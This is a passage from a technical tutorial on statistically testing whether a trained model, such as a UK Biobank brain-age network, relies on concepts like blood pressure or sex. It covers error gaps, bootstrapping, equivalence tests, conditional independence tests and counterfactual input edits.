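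If a correlated concept changes noticeably, the researcher can try to draw a new decorrelated set in which that concept keeps its natural correlation with age. In the example, this would mean removing the correlation between alcohol and age while keeping the one between blood pressure and age at 0.5. Any remaining gap could not come from the change in blood pressure. But each concept held fixed this way uses up more data.

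None of this works for variables that nobody recorded. If UK Biobank had no blood pressure readings, the alcohol test in the example would still give a gap of 0.028 years, and the correlation matrices could look perfect. The same problem limits the conclusion about hip fractures. Matching on the urgency of the order and the scanner probably also makes patients more alike in general frailty, which was not one of the 20 variables. The fully matched test therefore shows that the model depended on the recorded variables or on something correlated with them, and more matching on the same records cannot tell us which.

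## Deciding whether an error gap is real

A decorrelated set and its control contain different people, so a model's errors on them will differ slightly by chance even if the model doesn't rely on the concept. A researcher therefore has to compare the error gap with the gaps that chance alone produces.

### The brain-age results

Rane and colleagues obtained five gaps, one per network, for each of the six concepts they could test. The table gives the average and standard deviation of each concept's five gaps.

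| Concept | Average gap (years) | Standard deviation across networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner table position | −0.069 | 0.029 |
| Systolic blood pressure | +0.038 | 0.043 |
| Alcohol use | −0.031 | 0.016 |
| Household income | +0.024 | 0.043 |
| Sex | +0.015 | 0.031 |
| Snap reaction time | +0.010 | 0.022 |

The largest gap is only about 25 days, and it is in the opposite direction from what proxy use would produce. For each concept and network, the team ran a two-sided bootstrap test to get a P value, the probability of a gap at least this far from zero in either direction if the true gap were zero. They call a concept's gap significant only if the largest of its five P values is below 0.05/6, or 0.0083, where dividing by six corrects for testing six concepts. The smallest of the 30 P values was 0.07, so no gap was close to significant. An earlier version of the preprint used a normal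 approximation instead of the bootstrap and also found no significant gaps.

### Why the five networks are not five experiments

Any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training data, and the team tested all of them on the same participants. If the decorrelated set happens to include a few people whose brains look unusually old, all five networks will probably overestimate their ages, and all five gaps will rise.

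Each network's measured gap is the sum of the true average gap, an error from which people happened to be in the test sets, and an error from random variation in that network's training. The first error is much the same for all five networks, so the standard deviation across them mostly reflects variation in training. It doesn't show how much the gap would change if different people were tested.

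The result for table position shows how misleading this can be. If the five gaps were independent measurements, their average of −0.069 years would have a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of 0.029/√5, or 0.013 years. A t-test would then give a P value of about 0.006, which is significant even after correcting for six concepts. Yet none of the five networks had a P value below 0.07 in its own test.

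Combining the P values causes the same problem. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests, turns five P values of 0.07 into one of about 0.003. But if the networks make identical errors on the same people, the five tests are the same result repeated, and the correct combined value is still 0.07.

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) warns about a milder form of this mistake. In ordinary cross-validation, each fold has its own test cases, but the folds are not independent because their training data overlap. In his simulations, error bars calculated from the spread across folds were at best about 70% as wide as they should have been.

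The rule that Rane and colleagues use avoids the problem. If at least one network has no true gap, the rule can give a false alarm only when that network's P value falls below the threshold, however strongly the tests depend on each other. However, the rule is more likely to miss a real gap. If each network's test has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the chance that all five detect it is 80% if their results always agree, but only 33% if they are independent. A researcher could instead average each person's absolute error over the five networks and run a single test on these averages.

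### How small a gap the test can detect

The team did no formal sample-size calculation, because the available UK Biobank records determined how many people they could use. The following calculation uses the preprint's error figures but is not from the preprint.

If the model's errors follow a normal distribution and have a mean absolute size of 2.89 years, the absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 2.18 years, close to the 2.2 in the reference set. For two separate sets of n people each,

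standard error of the gap = 2.18 × √(2/n).

A gap is significant at the 0.05/6 level if it is at least 2.64 standard errors from zero. For the measured gap to have an 80% chance of reaching this threshold, the true gap must be 3.48 standard errors (2.64 + 0.84).

| People in each set | Standard error (years) | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.218 | 0.76 |
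| 1,000 | 0.097 | 0.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.044 | 0.15 |
| 57,000 | 0.013 | 0.045 |

The last row shows the gap calculated earlier for a model whose predictions differ by nine months between men and women of the same age. These figures are for one network, and requiring all five to be significant makes a gap harder to detect.

The preprint gives only the minimum set size, 200, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the tests' sensitivity. Two separate sets drawn from a pool of 16,661 people can have at most 8,330 each, and at that size the smallest detectable gap is 0.12 years. Balancing the concept would shrink the sets and make that gap larger.

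The smallest P value, 0.07, suggests a lower limit on the size of the sets for at least one concept. It means the gap was about 1.8 standard errors from zero. Given the averages and standard deviations in the first table, no individual network can have had a gap much larger than 0.13 years, so the standard error in that test was at most about 0.07 years. This implies that each set had roughly 2,000 people or more and that the smallest detectable gap was at most 0.24 years. The sets for the other concepts could have been smaller.

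The test could easily have missed the gap of about 0.12 years that the best possible use of blood pressure would produce.

For classifiers, the required test set size depends strongly on how much the model uses the concept. The earlier classifier that used only the ruler had a gap of 40 percentage points, which about 20 pictures in each set would usually be enough to detect. The classifier that used the ruler as a hint had an error rate of 6% at the natural correlation and 10% when the correlation was removed. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 720 pictures in each set, even without a correction for testing several concepts.

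Published studies are often small. Varoquaux found a median sample size of 89 across 642 neuroimaging studies. With 100 independent cases and a true accuracy of 75%, the measured accuracy can easily be 7 points too high or too low. In cross-validation on real brain data, he found errors of about 10 points in measured accuracy. An error gap is even noisier because it is the difference between two such measurements.

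### Getting more precision from the same pool

Much of this noise comes from comparing two separate groups of people, and a researcher can avoid most of it by using the whole pool for both sides of the comparison.

In the four-group example, the gap is 0.3 times the difference in average error between the 200 people whose blood pressure and age disagree and the other 800. The errors have a standard deviation of 2.18 years, so the difference between the groups has a standard error of 0.17 years, and the gap has a standard error of 0.3 times that, or about 0.05 years. With two separate sets of 280 people from the same pool, the gap's standard error would be 0.18 years. Each set would have to include more than 3,500 people to match the precision of the full pool.

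This is the weighting method described earlier, with the unweighted pool as the control. The same people contribute to both averages, so a person with an unusually large error raises both, and much of that effect cancels in the difference between them. The advantage is greatest when the correlation is weak, because the weights are close to 1 and the two averages are nearly the same.

For sex, with a correlation of 0.3, a weighted comparison could detect the gap of 0.045 years with about 3,000 people in total, whereas two separate sets would need 57,000 each. The calculation treats age as two equal groups and assumes errors vary equally in all groups, so the true number could be somewhat higher. Still, UK Biobank probably contains enough people for a far more sensitive test than the one Rane and colleagues ran, so a weighted estimate should accompany the separate sets.

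### Bootstrapping the gap

The bootstrap estimates chance variation by drawing new samples from the people already in the data. It draws *with replacement*, so some people appear several times in a new sample and others not at all. For one finished model and one pair of sets, the steps are:

1. In each set, go through every age bin and draw as many people as it contains, with replacement. In the decorrelated set, do this separately for each concept group within the bin.
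2. Compute the error gap from the people drawn.
3. Repeat both steps 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps. This is a 95% confidence interval.

The bootstrap draws within age bins because the researcher fixed the number of people in each bin when building the sets. If it ignored the bins, the mix of ages would vary slightly between samples. This would add back variation that the matching had removed, and the interval would be too wide. A bin with only one person makes the interval too narrow, since every new sample contains that same person. It is better to merge such a bin with its neighbour.

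The bootstrap should also draw whole patients rather than single images, because two X-rays of the same hip provide less information than X-rays of two different people. In the hip-fracture study, for example, the random control contained 416 images from 275 patients.

A stricter threshold needs more repetitions. A two-sided test at 0.05/6 leaves 0.42% of the gaps in each tail. With 1,000 repetitions, that is about four gaps, which is too few for a stable estimate, while 10,000 repetitions leave about 42.

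A single draw of the two sets may also be unlucky and give a misleading gap. Redrawing both sets many times and averaging the gaps removes this source of chance. In the four-group example, this lowers the standard error from 0.18 to 0.05 years, the same as with weighting, because everyone in the pool eventually contributes.

More redraws can't lower the standard error further. If the 1,000 redraws were independent experiments, it would be 0.006 years, but this figure is about nine times too small because every redraw takes its mismatched cases from the same 200 people. If these people happen to have unusually large errors, the average error will be unusually large over any number of redraws. To include this uncertainty, the researcher has to bootstrap the pool and recalculate the average for each resampled pool.

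### Testing many concepts

If a model relies on none of six concepts, six independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. With 30 concepts, the number that Rane and colleagues supplied to ICON, the chance is 79%. Dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, even if the tests aren't independent.

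For six concepts, the correction requires about 54% more people for the same power. *Holm's method* gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest P value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first P value above its threshold.

In an audit, missing a harmful shortcut can be worse than investigating a false alarm. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2018) suggest in *The Same Analysis Approach* separating a few important tests, for confounds that researchers expect to be strong, from a larger number of precautionary ones. They correct only the precautionary tests for multiple comparisons. For a brain-age model, the short list of important tests might include one for scanner settings. Researchers have to write this list before calculating any gaps, because otherwise they could add every interesting result to it.

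Choices about the analysis can cause false alarms, just as extra tests can. Varoquaux took brain scans of one person looking at faces or places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that a classifier should do no better than 50%. He then tried almost 50 standard combinations of classifier and settings. With all 12 sessions, their accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%, but with only four sessions, the highest was 71%. An auditor who tries several error measures and numbers of bins could find a convincing but false gap, and so should fix these choices in advance too.

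### What a null result allows a researcher to claim

A gap that isn't significant may still be large, and the confidence interval shows how large it could be. Suppose the blood pressure test had 2,000 people in each set. The measured gap of 0.038 years would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.17. This includes both zero and 0.12, the gap expected from the best possible use of blood pressure, so the result would be consistent with a model that ignores blood pressure and with one that uses it as well as possible.

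Even so, the upper limit means that removing the correlation probably raises the error by no more than 0.17 years, or about two months. Since the usual error is almost three years, that may satisfy someone who only wants to know whether the model will stay accurate in a population without the correlation. Claiming that brain age is more than a measure of blood pressure requires stronger evidence.

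To claim that a gap is negligible, a researcher can use an *equivalence test*. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that the gap is zero and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large to ignore. The procedure is:

1. Before looking at the results, choose a margin, the smallest gap that would matter.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap.
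3. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, conclude that the gap is negligible.

This is a test at the 5% level, even though it uses a 90% interval. The interval leaves 5% on each side, and a true gap at or beyond the margin can produce a false pass on only one side.

With 2,000 people per set, the 90% interval for blood pressure would run from −0.08 to 0.15 years. Blood pressure would pass with a margin of 0.2 years but fail with a margin of 0.1. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval would make the test meaningless, because some margin is always wide enough to contain the interval.

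Small margins require large sets. If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about 2,000 people per set for a margin of 0.2 years, 8,200 for 0.1 and 33,000 for 0.05. Two sets of 8,200 would use almost the whole hold-out pool. A weighted comparison would also need far fewer people here.

Because the gap is proportional to the natural correlation, the margin should be too. A researcher can decide how large a difference in predictions would matter among people of the same age, then use the earlier formula to convert that difference to a gap. If the correlation is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the margin must be a third as wide, and two separate sets must be nine times as large.

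Equivalence tests need no Bonferroni correction if a researcher claims that *all* the gaps are negligible. That claim requires every test to pass, so the risk of making it wrongly is at most 5%. A researcher who reports only the concepts that passed does need the correction.

### Checking the procedure with negative controls

A *negative control* is a test on data where the true gap is zero. If the test still produces a gap, something in the procedure is wrong.

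One way to create such data is to shuffle the concept among people of similar age. For example, the researcher randomly exchanges the blood pressure readings of everyone aged 50 or 51, then does the same in every other age bin. The shuffled readings still rise with age, but they have nothing to do with any individual's scan, so the model can't rely on them. (Shuffling the readings across the whole pool would also remove their correlation with age, which would leave the test with nothing to remove.)

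The researcher then runs the full procedure on, say, 1,000 shuffled versions. The gaps should centre on zero, and their spread shows how much a gap varies by chance. The share of shuffled gaps at least as far from zero as the real one is a P value that doesn't assume a normal distribution.

This check can't detect a composition error, such as the false gap in the two-scanner example. Once the researcher shuffles the scanner labels, the rare label is no longer associated with blurry images, and the false gap disappears.

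Another negative control compares the model's errors on two control sets that both keep the natural correlation. These errors should differ only by chance. The comparison is most informative when one set is drawn before the decorrelated set and the other afterwards. If the sets are large enough, it can then reveal the mistake of drawing the control at random from the people left over.

The organisers of a public competition to diagnose schizophrenia from brain scans scored every entry on two test sets, one of 30 people and one of 28. When Varoquaux compared the two scores for each entry, he found differences of around 15 percentage points in either direction. An error gap of 10 points between sets this small would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

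### Running the whole analysis on known data

Görgen and colleagues recommend running the complete analysis unchanged on data that should give a known answer. They suggest using variables from the experimental design, extra measurements such as reaction times, and simulated data with no effect. In their main example, a balanced design fails even though each step looks correct.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether brain activity differs between two conditions, A and B. Each of four scanning runs contains one trial of each. To prevent the order from affecting the result, the researcher *counterbalances* it, so that A comes first in two runs and B comes first in the other two. The condition has no effect, and the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second.

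| Run | Order | Measurement for A | Measurement for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | A, B | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | B, A | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | B, A | 20 | 10 |

A and B both average 15, so a t-test correctly finds no difference. Suppose the researcher instead uses leave-one-run-out cross-validation, which trains a classifier on three runs and tests it on the fourth. If run 1 is the test run, A averages 16.7 and B averages 13.3 in the other three, so the classifier learns that higher values mean A. But in run 1, B has the higher value, and the classifier gets both trials wrong. The same happens with every other run, so accuracy is 0% instead of the expected 50%.

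The four runs are balanced only as a group. Holding one out for testing leaves two training runs with the opposite order and one with the same order, so the training data always favor the wrong prediction for the test run.

A conventional t-test on reaction times would miss this. If reaction times also depend only on trial order, the t-test finds no difference between A and B, but the same cross-validated classifier has 0% accuracy on them, which reveals the problem. Testing the classifier on simulated noise would also miss it, because the noise has no order effect and accuracy averages about 50%.

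Görgen and colleagues used the same approach to evaluate two solutions. Leaving out two runs at a time, one with each order, gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. Choosing the order of each run at random gives 50% on average over many experiments, but a single experiment gives 0% in three eighths of the possible designs, 75% in half of them and 100% in the remaining eighth.

An audit of a finished model avoids this failure because it involves no training after the data is balanced. The failure can return if a researcher balances a whole data set and then trains and tests new models on parts of it that aren't themselves balanced.

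Their other example comes from real scans of 17 people who pressed a button with their left or right index finger. A classifier seemed to detect which finger they had used from activity across large parts of the brain in the first two seconds after the press, before blood flow could have responded. Each run had 12 left presses but only 3 right ones, and the analysis combined each kind into one estimate. The right-hand estimates were noisier as a result, and the classifier had detected that difference in noise. With 12 presses with each finger, no cluster in those first two seconds remained significant after correction.

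A researcher can apply this approach to an error gap by replacing the model's predictions with artificial ones. Predictions made from a person's true age plus random noise should give a gap near zero for every concept. Predictions made from blood pressure alone should give a large gap in the blood pressure test. With a correlation of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 7.5 years for age, the expected gap is almost a year. If the procedure doesn't detect a gap of about that size, it has little chance of detecting the much smaller gap a neural network might produce.

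## Testing whether predictions vary with the concept at a fixed target

The error gap can be tiny even when a model predicts noticeably different ages for men and women of the same age. A *conditional independence test* checks for that difference without using the model's error.

Its null hypothesis is that the prediction is independent of the concept among people with the same target and the same values of the other recorded concepts. With ŷ for the prediction, c for the concept and z for everything held fixed, this is

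ŷ ⊥ c | z.

When Rane and colleagues ran such a test on their brain-age model, z contained each person's actual age and the seven other concepts they selected. Age has to be in z because an accurate model's predictions correlate with everything that correlates with age.

Few people share exactly the same eight values, so researchers can't just compare people who match on all of them. Instead, they can use regressions to remove the effect of z, or shuffle the concept's values across people while preserving the concept's relationship with z.

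### Multiplying the residuals

Rane and colleagues used the *generalised covariance measure*, which takes the first approach. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, define it as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts ŷ from z. Subtract its result from each person's ŷ to get the prediction residual.
2. Fit a regression that predicts c from z, and subtract in the same way to get the concept residual.
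3. Multiply the two residuals for each person. Call the product R.
4. Divide the average product by its standard error:

T = R̄ / (s / √n),

where R̄ is the average of the n products and s is their standard deviation.

If the null hypothesis is true and the regressions are accurate, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level.

In the following example with eight people, z is age alone and the regressions are the averages at each age. The concept is 1 for high blood pressure and 0 otherwise.

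| Age | Predicted age | High blood pressure | Prediction residual | Concept residual | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | −2 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 51 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 52 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 50 | 55 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 56 | 0 | −3 | −0.75 | 2.25 |
| 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 61 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

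The products average 0.75 and have a standard deviation of 0.88, so the standard error is 0.31 and T is 2.4. This gives a P value of 0.016. At both ages, people with high blood pressure get higher predictions.

A partial correlation uses the same residuals but divides by the product of their separate standard deviations. This can cause false alarms when both residuals vary more for some people than for others. In an example by Shah and Peters, ŷ and c are each z multiplied by separate, independent noise. The null hypothesis is true, but the partial correlation's standard error is too small by a factor of √3, so a test at the 5% level would reject about 26% of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation of the residuals' products avoids this.

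The measure can still miss dependence that changes direction. If a model adds a year to its age predictions for men under 55 and subtracts a year for men over 55, the products can cancel and leave T near zero.

### Why no test works for every kind of data

Shah and Peters prove that when z is continuous, any test that keeps its false alarm rate at 5% for every possible distribution of the data will detect real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random 5% of the time.

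The proof encodes the concept in z. Suppose someone is 54.3 years old with a blood pressure of 145, and we change the recorded age to 54.30000145. If we do this for everyone, exact age determines blood pressure, so blood pressure adds no further information and the null hypothesis is true. But the ages have barely changed, so a test that rejected the null on the original data would almost certainly reject it on the altered data too, which would be a false positive.

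The result doesn't apply if z takes only a few values, because a researcher can then test for independence within each one. Otherwise, the researcher has to assume something about the data. For the generalised covariance measure, the main assumption is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows. Each regression can therefore improve fairly slowly, and a very accurate one can make up for a less accurate one.

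Errors are most harmful when both regressions make them for the same people. For example, if predicted age and blood pressure both level off in old age, straight-line regressions overshoot both for the oldest people, so the products of their residuals are positive even if the null hypothesis is true.

The brain-age model's predictions for people of the same age have a standard deviation of about 3.3 years. If the regression for predicted age were typically off by five months, the regression for the concept were off by a comparable amount, and the two errors always rose and fell together, T would shift by about 1 with 3,738 people. At a threshold of 0.05/8, this would raise the false alarm rate from 0.6% to about 4%.

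### Shuffling the concept

If z takes only a few values, the researcher can shuffle the concept among people with the same z and recompute the statistic. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this the *local permutation test*.

In the eight-person example, there are four ways to assign the blood pressure readings at age 50 and four at age 60, so 16 in total. Only the observed assignment gives an average product as far from zero as 0.75, so the P value is 1/16, or 0.06. The normal approximation gave 0.016, which was too low because the sample is so small.

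For a continuous z, researchers often shuffle within bins, but binning means the test no longer guarantees its false alarm rate. In a 10-year age bin, older people tend to have both higher blood pressure and higher predicted ages. Shuffling breaks that link, so the real data can look unusual even if the model ignores blood pressure.

Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, solve this by making some shuffles more likely than others. The probability of each arrangement is proportional to how well it fits the relationship between c and z:

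P(arrangement) ∝ q(c₁ | z₁) × q(c₂ | z₂) × … × q(cₙ | zₙ),

where q(c | z) is the probability, or the density, of a concept value c for someone with z, and each c is the value that the arrangement gives to that person.

Suppose 20% of younger people and 80% of older people have high blood pressure, as in the earlier four-group example. Take a younger person with normal pressure and an older one with high pressure. Their current arrangement has a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the arrangement with their readings swapped has a weight of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The test therefore swaps them with a probability of 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. If they were in the same age group, the probability would be 50%.

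The researcher draws M arrangements and computes

P = (1 + number of arrangements with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (1 + M).

The test is valid if q is correct, whatever the distribution of the model's predictions. In practice researchers have to estimate q, but they can do so using data from people for whom they have no model predictions. UK Biobank, for example, has ages and blood pressure readings for many people it never scanned.

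### Confounder tests

Spisak (2021), in *Statistical Quantification of Confounding Bias in Predictive Modelling*, uses this method to test two different null hypotheses:

- The *partial confounder test* has the null hypothesis ŷ ⊥ c | y, where y is the target. It estimates how the concept varies with the target, shuffles the concept accordingly, and measures how well the real and shuffled concepts explain the predictions.
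- The *full confounder test* has the null hypothesis ŷ ⊥ y | c and shuffles the target instead. Rejecting it means that the concept alone can't account for the model's success.

In 94% to 100% of simulation runs with 1,000 people, the partial test detected a concept that explained about 4% of the variance in the predictions. In 38% to 84% of runs with 50 people, it detected a concept that explained about 12%. The false alarm rate stayed near 5% unless the data were extremely far from a normal distribution.

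Spisak also tested a model that predicts fluid intelligence from brain connectivity. The partial test rejected its null hypothesis for both age group and the period when the scan took place, so the predictions varied with each concept even when intelligence was held fixed. The full test also rejected its null hypothesis for both, so neither concept explained all of the model's success.

The two tests are particularly informative together. A second model predicted autism from brain connectivity, and its predictions depended on head motion. Spisak regressed motion out of the inputs to correct this, but motion then explained 36% of the variance in the predictions, up from 11%. The variance shared by predictions and diagnosis fell from 13% to 2%. The partial test still rejected its null hypothesis, but the full test gave a P value of 0.1. We would expect these results from a model that detects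 little besides motion.

### Sequential tests

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *Testing Semantic Importance via Betting*, test concepts one case at a time instead of collecting all the data first. They study image classifiers built on models such as CLIP, which represent pictures and words in the same numerical space, so they can measure without human labels how much of a concept such as "tail" a picture contains.

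One of their tests bets against the null hypothesis that a prediction is independent of a concept given the other concepts:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Take a new picture, and make a copy of its data in which a random draw replaces the value of the tested concept. The draw comes from the concept's distribution given the other concepts.
3. Bet part of the wealth on telling the real data from the copy, using what earlier pictures revealed.
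4. Reject the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20. Otherwise, return to step 2.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real data and the copy have the same distribution, so the bet is fair and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly the test rejects. If the wealth grows by 10% per picture, it reaches 20 after 32 pictures, and at 5% it reaches 20 after 62. A p-value can't rank concepts this way, because it doesn't measure the size of an effect. The ranking worked in their experiments, but they leave statistical guarantees for rejection times to future work.

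The main limitation for an audit is that this null hypothesis doesn't hold the true target fixed, so an auditor would need to add that condition.

A more recent paper is *Deep nonparametric conditional independence tests for images* (2026) by Simnacher and colleagues. Rane and colleagues cite it when they recommend checking ICON's findings with further tests.

### The brain-age results

Rane and colleagues ran the generalised covariance measure on the 3,738 people in their reference test set who had records for all eight concepts. For the regressions, they used random forests, each of which averaged the predictions of 500 decision trees. They repeated the test for each of the five networks.

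| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Average χ² | Largest P value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scan date | 1 | – | 89.30 | below 0.001 |
| Snap reaction time | 2 | 3 | 19.15 | below 0.001 |
| Alcohol use | 3 | – | 28.99 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | 1.87 | 0.48 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 5 | 5 | 10.89 | 0.0065 |
| Household income | – | 4 | 8.06 | 0.011 |
| Sex | – | 2 | 2.40 | 0.44 |
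| Employment status | – | 1 | 6.41 | 0.15 |

The ranks exclude age and cover only each method's top five. For a concept recorded as a single number, χ² equals T² and averages about 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

The team applied the same rule as for the error gaps, this time with a threshold of 0.05/8, or 0.00625. Scan date, reaction time and alcohol use passed. These are the three concepts that ICON ranked highest, which the team presents as support for ICON's small scores.

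This exact match depends on the threshold, which blood pressure missed by only 0.00025. Under Holm's method, the thresholds for the fourth- and fifth-smallest P values are 0.05/5 and 0.05/4, so blood pressure and household income would both pass, but employment status would not.

Five concepts would then be significant, including household income, which only the probe ranked highly. At the team's threshold, three of ICON's top five concepts are significant, compared with one of the probe's. With Holm's method, four of ICON's and three of the probe's are significant. The results also depend on sample size. If all 5,000 people in the reference set had complete records and the dependence were equally strong, blood pressure and household income would probably both pass the team's threshold.

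ICON still does better, mainly because the probe's two highest-ranked concepts, employment status and sex, aren't significant under either method. The effect sizes, which don't depend on a threshold, also support ICON. The correlation between the two residuals is roughly √(χ²/n), which is 0.15 for scan date. Scan date therefore explains about 2.4% of the variation in predictions that remains after accounting for age and the other concepts. If age explains 77% of the total variation, which is ICON's estimate, scan date explains about 0.5% of the total, close to its ICON score of 0.4%.

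Table position is an exception. ICON gives it 0.1%, but the test suggests about 0.01%. Table position's correlation with scan date is about 0.5, so holding the date fixed may remove most of its association with the predictions. The null result means only that table position adds little beyond the other concepts.

### Why this test detects smaller effects

In the earlier example about sex, the model predicted an age 0.75 years higher for men than for women of the same age. With 3,738 people, we'd expect T to be about 6.6. A sample of 1,100 would be enough for 80% power at the 0.05/8 level. Detecting the same bias through the error gap takes about 3,000 people with weighting, or 57,000 in each of two separate sets.

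T measures β more directly than the error gap, 2(1 − α)βρ, which also depends on shrinkage and the natural correlation. T can detect a dependence on sex even if sex and age are uncorrelated, and stretching all the predictions doesn't change T.

The result for sex is therefore much more informative than its error gap. An average χ² of 2.40 corresponds to a difference of about two months between men and women of the same age, and a difference of more than about five months would be hard to reconcile with the data. These estimates are rough and assume that the difference has the same direction at most ages.

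The test also gives a result for employment status and scan date, for which the team couldn't build decorrelated sets. But it can't make up for missing combinations. If nobody aged 41 is retired, people of that age provide no information about retirement, so the result mostly describes older people.

### Why a rejection doesn't prove reliance

A model can use a legitimate sign of the target that also differs with the concept among people with the same target. For example:

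- age → loss of brain tissue → predicted age
- loss of brain tissue → slower reactions

Among people who are all 60, those who have lost more tissue get higher predicted ages and also react more slowly. The test therefore rejects its null hypothesis for reaction time, although the model uses tissue loss only as a sign of age.

For brain age, this dependence may even be desirable, because researchers want to use the predictions to identify people who are ageing faster than others of the same age. The error gap has the same problem, because it also depends on β.

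The result for scan date also has several possible explanations. The scanners may have changed over the years in ways that affect the predictions, in which case the model would be relying on an artifact. But the test did not hold imaging site fixed, and UK Biobank scanned 71% of these people in Cheadle and the rest in Newcastle and Reading. If the mix of sites changed over time, a model that responds to differences between sites would also produce a significant result for scan date.

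The scan date could also carry information about real ageing. The ages in the team's data run from 40 to 70, while the UK Biobank participants in the brain-age study by de Lange and colleagues were 45 to 82. The team may therefore have used people's ages when they joined UK Biobank, years before their scans. If so, people with later scans would tend to be older when scanned than others with the same recorded age, and an accurate model should give them higher predictions.

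The sign of T would help distinguish these explanations, because real ageing should make predictions rise with scan date, but χ² doesn't show the sign. A stronger check would repeat the test while holding imaging site and age at scan fixed.

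## Checking the answer by changing the concept or retraining the model

The tests described so far use a trained model's predictions on unaltered cases. They can show that predictions vary with a concept, but the cause could be something that accompanies the concept, such as the loss of brain tissue that goes with slow reactions. For a more direct check, a researcher can edit the input, erase the concept from the model's internal activity, or train a new model on balanced data, and then measure how the predictions change.

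| Check | What changes | What stays fixed | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing the input | The concept in each case | The model and the rest of the input | A harmless edit of the same size |
| Erasing the concept | The trace of the concept in one layer | The input and the model's weights | An equally large erasure of something else, and tests for damage to other concepts |
| Retraining | The training data, and so the weights | The network design and the amount of data | A model trained on an equally large sample with the natural correlation |

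Editing or erasing a concept tests whether changing it changes the model's prediction, which is the first of the three senses of "use". Retraining tests whether accuracy depends on the correlation, but in a new model rather than the original one.

### Editing the input

Goyal, Shalit and Kim (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a classifier f as

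E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

where f(I) is the classifier's output for an image I. The term do(C = 1) means that someone puts the concept into every image, and do(C = 0) means that someone takes it out. Comparing images that happen to contain a bicycle with images that don't would measure something else, because the bicycle images may also contain more cars.

They illustrate this with a network that distinguishes horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones are red. With enough training data, the network learned to ignore colour, so switching the colour of every bar had an average effect of zero. TCAV is a popular method that fits a probe for the concept and measures how the output responds when the activity moves in the probe's direction. It still gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

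An average effect of zero doesn't always mean the concept has no influence. If a ruler raised the melanoma score of half the pictures and lowered the score of the other half by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. The average size of the change, ignoring its sign, is worth reporting too.

Some concepts, such as a person's sex in a brain scan, can't be edited by hand the way a bar can be recoloured. For these, Goyal and colleagues train a network to generate images from labels, then generate pairs that differ only in the label for the concept. To check the generator, they suggest changing the class label itself, for example from "horizontal" to "vertical". If this barely changes the output of an accurate classifier, the generator is probably at fault. A generator that passes this check may still give wrong estimates for other concepts.

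In *DEPICT*, Jabbour and colleagues (2024) generate chest X-rays from captions that contain the patient's age, sex, body mass index and radiology report. They shuffle one of these items among the captions, generate new X-rays, and measure how much worse a classifier does. This applies the scrambling test of Fisher and colleagues to images. Like a decorrelated test set, it breaks the correlation between concept and target, but the generator can also produce combinations that are missing from the pool.

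Generated images can be harder to classify than real ones even when their captions haven't been scrambled. In a test with simple coloured shapes, the median AUC was 0.99 on real images and 0.91 on generated ones. The fair comparison is therefore between images generated from scrambled captions and images generated from the original captions.

The other weakness is that the generator may change more than the chosen trait. When Jabbour and colleagues scrambled age, sex or body mass index, a separate classifier's ability to detect lung opacities and lung lesions also changed. They had trained their pneumonia classifiers on data in which pneumonia was perfectly correlated with one of the three traits, so they knew which one mattered. Even so, they conclude only that each classifier relied on its trait either directly or through correlated concepts, and a resampled test set does not distinguish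 between these two possibilities either.

### How much any edit changes the output

Text is easier to edit than an X-ray, and researchers often test language models by changing a patient's gender in a case description. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, did this with 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they left the gender alone and reworded one sentence instead, it changed its answer on 14.1%.

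The difference is about seven questions. If the two sets of changed answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect of gender beyond that of rewording to an extra effect of about 4 points. Without the reworded versions, a researcher might have attributed all 14.9% to gender.

An edit always changes the words along with the concept, and the model may respond to the words. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words). The shares need to match because a larger paraphrase can change more answers. In a set of patient descriptions, paraphrasing 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers to one question, while paraphrasing 60% changed 14%.

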